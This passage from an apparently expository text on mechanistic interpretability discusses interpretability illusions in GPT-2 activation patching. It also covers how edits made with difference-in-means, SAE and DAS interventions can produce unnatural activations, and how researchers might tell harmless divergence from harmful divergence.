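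Their checks for GPT-2 can't settle this case either. The part of (1, 1, 0) that affects the output points along (0, 2, 1). Patching along that direction alone gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is again 5. Copying all three values also gives 5, so by these checks (1, 1, 0) isn't an illusion.

The case for calling the MLP direction an illusion is stronger in GPT-2. The usual signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so a rotation that exchanged the two roles would have to mix separate components of the model. Makelov and colleagues argue that this would make the explanation less natural, because attention heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work. They also think it unlikely that many MLPs contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Their result with random weights is the best evidence, since training can't have shaped a random MLP to represent the order of the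 names.

The disagreement is partly about definitions, because whether a direction is an illusion depends on whether one accepts the model's components as the right units of explanation. It is also partly empirical, since the reply attributes the practical examples to the experimental setup. Either way, the two extra patches in the GPT-2 table take little extra work. If an effect disappears both when the researcher removes the disconnected part and when the researcher copies the whole component, the direction is weak evidence about what the model normally does in that component.

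### Activations that no input produces

No sentence produces the edited activation (0, −1) in the two-dimensional example. The same was true of the patched activations in GPT-2. Before the patch, the order of the names had little effect on the MLP's contribution to the residual stream, but afterwards it had a strong effect in the opposite direction.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports such departures for three common methods: adding a difference in means, editing through an SAE, and DAS. The paper compares edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. The baseline is the distance between two samples of natural activations, since these also differ a little. The edited activations were further from the natural ones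 than this baseline, even though such methods achieve high accuracy on the model's behavior. A good output score therefore doesn't show that an edit meets the assumption that the model could meaningfully have the edited activation.

Each method can produce unnatural activations. A difference in means shifts every singular activation by the same vector, so the shifted activations keep the spread of the singular ones even if plural activations have a different spread. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. DAS combines part of one real activation with the rest of another, and the two parts may never otherwise occur together.

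Some unnatural combinations are unavoidable. RAVEL requires an edit that moves Paris to Asia but leaves its country and language unchanged, and no real city fits that description. Similarly, no addition problem has the ones digits 7 and 5 and a carry of 0. To produce a natural activation, an edit would also have to change the country or the digits, which would make it unselective. A benchmark that penalized distance from natural activations could therefore rank a selective edit below one that replaces Paris with a different city.

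### When divergence matters

An edited activation can diverge from natural ones without harm if later layers respond to it as they would to a natural activation with the new value. The divergence is harmful if the edit changes the output by triggering a computation that natural activations with that value don't trigger.

The two-dimensional example contains both kinds. A natural plural activation is (−1, 0), and the patch produced (0, −1), so each coordinate is off by 1. The first error is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers, while the second causes the entire effect. Distance alone can't distinguish them because they are the same size.

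We can tell the errors apart by undoing each one separately. The model still favors "are" if we set the first coordinate to −1, but the effect disappears if we set the second back to 0. In a real network, a researcher could look for natural activations with the desired value, move the edited activation towards them in stages, and check whether the effect survives. If the effect vanishes as soon as the activation becomes natural, the edit probably worked by activating something unusual.

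The GPT-2 experiment also tests a partial remedy, removing the disconnected part of a direction before patching. This eliminated most of the suspicious MLP direction's effect but little of the effect in the residual stream. The method is exact inside an MLP, where a single matrix determines which directions can reach the output. In the residual stream, researchers have to choose which later components to consider, and they could miss a dormant pathway through a component they leave out.

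An edit can produce a natural activation and still be uninformative. Copying a whole activation from another prompt gives a perfectly natural activation but doesn't isolate anything. The unrestricted featurizer in the addition example could also pass a test of naturalness. It could do all the arithmetic itself and then, to make the network answer 32, produce an activation almost identical to that of an ordinary problem with that answer, such as 20 + 12.
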